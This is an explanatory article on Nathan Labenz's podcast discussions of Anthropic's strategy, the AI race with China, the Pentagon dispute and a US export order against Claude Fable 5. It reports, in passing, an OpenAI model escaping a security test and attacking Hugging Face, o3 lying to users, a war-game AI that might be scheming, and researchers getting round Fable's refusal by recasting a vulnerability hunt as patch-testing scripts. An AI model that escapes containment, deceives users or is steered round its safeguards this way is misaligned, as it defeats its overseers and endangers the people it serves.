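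Labenz discussed the letter with Mowshowitz on 4 August in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution that Claude sponsored. By then an OpenAI model had broken out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Labenz also pointed out in his introduction that Claude "has similarly misbehaved", despite Anthropic's greater emphasis on character training. That weakens the case for racing, which depends on a careful lab producing noticeably safer models.

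Labenz was most interested in what a slowdown would look like in practice. Outside reviewers often get very little time with a new model, so he suggested that labs could agree to give them more before release. Mowshowitz answered that delaying releases might not slow the frontier. Labs would keep using their unreleased models to build the next ones, and the gap between what they had and what the public could see would widen. The same problem applies to the restraint that people once expected of Anthropic, because a lab that sells only its second-best model can still use its best one to race.

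Mowshowitz preferred to limit training itself, with the computing power allowed for frontier models falling as AI makes researchers more productive. He also suggested capping how much a lab may use a model it hasn't released. Labenz said he'd had similar ideas, and thought such a rule could help prevent "runaway internal and largely invisible processes".

He also proposed a much narrower deal, in which two labs could agree, for six months to begin with, not to train models on how much money those models make in the real economy. He thought this kind of training would be very profitable but would teach the models to deceive people, and that both companies would know it was a bad idea. Mowshowitz hoped they were already avoiding it without a deal. He was more worried about bad incentives that get into training by accident, which no list of banned methods would catch.

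Agreements like these would suit Anthropic's new policy, under which its promises to hold back depend largely on what competitors do. But Labenz kept struggling with how to word one. He couldn't define recursive self-improvement, though he thought he would know it when he saw it. OpenAI had recently cut its prices, apparently because one of its models had made the software that runs its AI more efficient. That is AI improving AI, and when Labenz wondered aloud whether he should ban it, he answered "Maybe still," even though he wants AI to become cheaper.

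Mowshowitz also believed that a lab which invested more in fixing its models' bad behaviour would have a more useful product within a year, and probably within six months, even if it took the resources from capabilities work. Meta and xAI had tried to compete with much weaker safety cultures, and both had fallen behind. If he is right, caution sets a lab back less than Anthropic assumes in its new policy. But the two companies had plenty of other problems, and he had also said that customers happily used OpenAI's o3 although it lied to them, because it was smarter.

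As of August 2026, Labenz had not decided whether Anthropic should be in the race. He distrusts the argument that the good guys have to be in it, but in these conversations he did not call on Anthropic to leave, and the remedies he explored were for labs to adopt together. In August he asked Mowshowitz at what point a person should start advocating a global pause, but didn't give his own answer. His sharpest question came in March, when he asked whether Anthropic should have said that it had a model it couldn't release. Mowshowitz talked about the good the company had done but did not quite answer the question, and Labenz changed the subject to the Pentagon.

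## What does he make of Anthropic's positions on China, the military and government power?

Dario Amodei wants the good guys to lead among countries as well as among labs. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 15,000 words, mostly about how much good AI could do. Soon afterwards Anthropic began working with the US military through Palantir, a defence contractor. The deal surprised people who had assumed a company so worried about safety would be dovish. Robert Wright, who had just written about the deal, told The Cognitive Revolution in late November that anyone who had read the end of Amodei's essay should have expected it.

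Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would take a clear lead in AI and hold rivals back by denying them advanced chips. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, increasingly isolating its worst adversaries. Eventually those adversaries would be better off accepting what the essay calls "the same bargain as the rest of the world", in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits of AI and avoid fighting "a superior foe". AI strategists call a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, because it guarantees victory in a war.

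Labenz thought the first part of the essay was perhaps the best recent account of why anyone should want advanced AI. In it, Amodei, who trained in biophysics, argues that AI could fit a century of medical progress into five or ten years. Labenz said he had "been crying for" a lab leader to offer such an account, and he considered recording the whole essay for his listeners.

He thought much less of the foreign policy, which he found short and rather blithe. It read to him like the work of a "tech guy" who expects a simple solution where there may not be one. He called the bargain "an offer they can't refuse" and complained that nobody had specified the terms or made clear whether the Chinese government would survive them. He understood Amodei to expect powerful AI in about 2027, so Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would probably settle the matter. In his introduction to the episode, Labenz called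 the strategy extremely risky and feared it would "leave all of humanity losers".

### The war game

Wright's main objection concerned Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. When China and the West both bought them, an invasion that wrecked the factories would have hurt both sides. Export controls, the US rules that limit sales of such chips and the machines that make them, have left China with less to lose. Labenz had heard this argument in AI circles, but not often. He added a point from Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked why TSMC would still be standing if China's leaders believed what American lab leaders say about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Mowshowitz's answer was that they don't believe it yet. Labenz took this to mean they might act very differently once they did.

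He had just come from The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI and national security people, where large majorities of both groups seemed to favour the controls. He didn't see why their worries about AI should lead them to that view. When he asked a former national security official there how China would respond, the official admitted having no good answer.

The conference also included a four-hour war game set in 2027. Labenz played the AI companies' safety teams, the public and the press. Another participant played the AI and secretly rolled dice to determine whether it was benevolent or scheming. In the scenario, AI begins the year doing passable office work and ends it more capable than people, with China slightly behind because it has fewer chips.

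The AI passed its safety tests, although it sometimes solved problems in ways nobody could explain. Labenz decided that no experiment he could run in the time available would justify carrying on, so he demanded a speed limit. The player running OpenAI refused because of China. Some of the safety staff went to Congress, which formed a committee that did little. Labenz added mass protests and bombings of data centres to the game, but they didn't slow anything down either. Then China saw that it was about to run out of options, and war broke out over Taiwan. The players guessed that each side had a roughly even chance of winning. The US president handed the military over to the AI, which won, and China accepted a face-saving peace instead of using its nuclear weapons. The players learned only at the end that the AI had been fairly benign.

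A few hours of role-play can't show how China would behave, and the organisers had chosen a scenario with very fast progress. The result doesn't clearly count against Amodei, since America got its decisive advantage and China took the deal. But reaching that outcome took a war, and a good ending depended on China's restraint and a lucky dice roll.

Labenz admitted that he had no good alternative, saying "the cupboard is a bit bare at the moment." He imagined Chinese and American researchers working together on a guarded Pacific island with its own reactor and data centre, but recognised that each government would suspect the other of racing ahead in secret at home. He thought vivid demonstrations of AI escaping its developers' control might persuade both governments to slow down, and he credited Anthropic with much of that research. His other suggestions were modest, such as more contact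 between scientists, sister cities, and leaving TikTok alone unless there was a war.

He also agreed with the hawks on one point, that America should be able to make advanced chips at home. But he didn't want the American and Chinese economies to separate, because he thought that would make war easier. He was happy to be called a China dove, but made clear he didn't admire Xi's government. He thought AI was far more likely to bring disaster on everyone than to leave his grandchildren speaking Chinese.

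### Amodei's case for export controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and seemed very cheap. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued against the many people who took this as proof that the chip controls had failed. He later told ChinaTalk that people who hadn't been following the field had mistaken a long-running fall in costs for something new. He didn't regard DeepSeek's researchers "themselves as adversaries", NBC DFW reported, but he considered the controls more important than ever.

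His argument depends on his expectation that the most powerful models would need millions of chips. If China can get them, it could combine such models with its industrial base and military advantages and take a commanding lead in everything. If it can't, only America and its allies will have the models, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described this more harshly as a choice between living under all-powerful American AI and all-powerful Chinese AI.

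This explains why Amodei doesn't want an even contest, but it gives Labenz more reason to worry. A Chinese official reading the essay would learn that America's lead is meant to last and that China has little time to respond.

Labenz returned to the subject in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, recorded on 11 February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had just released new models on the same day, although both had admitted that they had trouble testing them for danger. "I don't see China driving the need to do that," he said. He blamed the rivalry between the two companies and feared a race to the bottom. By then they were attacking each other in Super Bowl advertisements.

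His guest Jeremie Harris, of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, agreed about the race to the bottom but thought no American slowdown could work until someone dealt with China. Harris was also sure the export controls were effective. He said that before DeepSeek became famous, its chief executive had complained that a lack of chips was holding the company back. Labenz didn't challenge this, but it doesn't really answer his objection. He had worried in 2024 about what China might do if cornered, and effective controls will corner it sooner.

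Neither man seems to have changed his mind much. Amodei repeated his position on China in another interview that year, according to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, from the summer of 2026, list *Machines of Loving Grace* as "endorsed in part 1, disputed in part 2". They also cite a warning Amodei wrote in 2017 that technology races can raise the risk of safety catastrophes.

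### The dispute with the Department of War

By early 2026 Claude was running on classified military networks, and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department gave it until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to back down. That deadline fell three days after the company had loosened its own safety policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials threatened to blacklist Anthropic from defence work and perhaps force it to hand over the technology anyway. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in either use. If that was true, the dispute was mostly over who sets the limits.

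In a statement, Anthropic said that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. It objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, saying that today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved, but that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day. It had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

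Labenz's objection goes further. In the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled past debates with Mowshowitz about a hard red line against autonomous lethal systems, and said Amodei was "much more into that kind of thing than I am". He and Anthropic both opposed these weapons in 2026, but for different reasons, and they would disagree if a model became reliable enough. Mowshowitz thought this half of the dispute had almost no substance, because nobody sensible wanted a language model firing weapons yet.

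He thought the dispute was really about surveillance. American law lets the government buy and analyse huge amounts of commercial data about its citizens, so a promise to stay within the law rules out very little. Mowshowitz said the department could do whatever the law allowed, but Anthropic should be free to refuse to help.

After the deadline passed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that at its narrowest bars the use of a company's products in work on government contracts. Anthropic sued. Labenz found it striking that Amodei "was not that scared of the department of war". He believed Amodei sincerely wanted to be a patriotic American, within limits, but he also suspected that Anthropic thought it could do without the government. The contract brought in little money, and every investor he had seen take a position wanted to buy Anthropic shares rather than sell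 them.

This gave Labenz some sympathy for the government. He thought it had been incompetent and understood little about AI, but he could see why officials might worry that these companies were about to rival it in power. He said it no longer sounded so crazy that an AI company could raise a robot army and challenge the state, an idea he attributed to Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

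Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Amodei was afraid, though maybe not afraid enough, and had decided to stand on principle and accept the consequences. Anthropic's later conduct fits this reading a little better than it fits Labenz's. The company promised an orderly handover and did not threaten to withdraw Claude, an approach Labenz called "very servile". A company that felt it didn't need the government could have been less accommodating. Mowshowitz thought the approach was right, because withdrawing Claude during military operations would have confirmed the department's worst accusation.

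Labenz was more troubled by what the dispute showed about the United States. He said the country was "becoming more chinese looking all the time" while Americans proclaimed the superiority of their values. He had in mind a president who could start a war without feeling any need to justify it to the public, and reports that officials were going from company to company warning them off Anthropic. He still expected Anthropic to win in court and keep most of its customers. But Amodei's plan would give a coalition led by this government a decisive advantage over everyone else, so the plan is good only if the government can be trusted with that advantage.

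### The order against Fable

On a Friday night in June 2026, days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on the model. Amodei had wanted such controls used against China, but these shut down his company's best product. Some of Anthropic's staff also lost access, because the order covered foreigners working there.

The controls followed a report by outside researchers that they had got round Fable's safeguards. Prakash Narayanan, Labenz's co-host, relayed an account of their paper from a security researcher who had read it. By that account, they gave Fable code with known or planted flaws and asked it to look for security problems, but it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and with several manual steps turned the repairs into scripts for testing the patches. Mowshowitz pointed out that weaker models would do the same without objection. As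 Mowshowitz understood it, officials panicked, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable down, and imposed the controls when the company refused.

Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that he was cynical at first and suspected the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. Claude was a sponsor of the episode, but he gave much of it to people who might prove him wrong. Hammond had also suspected a punishment at first, but came to think that a miscommunication with Amazon and a new review process for cyber risks explained more of what happened. He told Anthropic to stop neglecting its relationships in Washington. Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates, was glad about the order. He called it a clown show but thought it had shown that a government could pause AI.

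Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the AI company AE Studio, was the most critical of Labenz's own side. He said AI safety people should be pleased that the government was finally acting, and that their politics made this hard to see. In his surveys, fewer than 2% of alignment researchers were right of centre. According to the show notes, Labenz accepted the correction. The machine-made transcript attributes the reply "I might be guilty of what you're saying" to Hammond, but it almost certainly came from Labenz, who then asked Rosenblatt how he would know whether he was right.

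Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, doubted that the order was lawful, because cloud services are not exports under the Commerce Department's own guidance. He also thought that punishing Anthropic for its views would raise a serious First Amendment problem, even if the department had the power to issue the order.

Labenz had doubts about Anthropic's strategy as well as the government's behaviour. People at the company often told him that the leading lab must be one willing to give up its lead at the critical moment and spend the time making AI safe. He was "a little skeptical or allergic" to this because of its "better us than them" feel, and he feared that such well-intentioned reasoning might lead to disaster. He also asked whether Anthropic would be *allowed* to use its lead that way. Mowshowitz answered that the order was already making Anthropic lose some of its lead, at a time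 it had not chosen.

Labenz thought the AI safety world, including Anthropic, kept "getting their game board turned over on them" at bad moments. It had happened to OpenAI's board when it tried to dismiss Sam Altman. Now the government had done the same to Anthropic, which believed it had handled everything properly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had made an avoidable mistake and should have taken Fable down for a few days to show good faith, while saying publicly that the White House had asked it to.

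Labenz was more willing to consider whether Anthropic could leave the United States, borrowing an argument from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. He guessed that 90% of its staff might follow it to Canada. Mowshowitz rejected the idea because the data centres, investors and most of the customers are American or within America's reach, and "you do not go to war with the United States". Labenz didn't expect a move either, and conceded afterwards that Mowshowitz was probably right.

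The Commerce Department lifted the controls in a letter dated 30 June, which CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* lists among its readings. While the controls were in force, Labenz was puzzled by how "incredibly docile" the people most affected were. Nobody had leaked the government's earlier letter to him or, as far as he knew, to the public. He and Narayanan also discussed a secret national AI project in the desert, cut off from the world. Labenz hoped it would never happen, but he was confident that enough researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI would join, because many wouldn't know what to do with themselves outside the work. One person at Anthropic had told him, "I miss being a good friend." This was a change from 2023, when he had counted on employees to stop a lab that went wrong.
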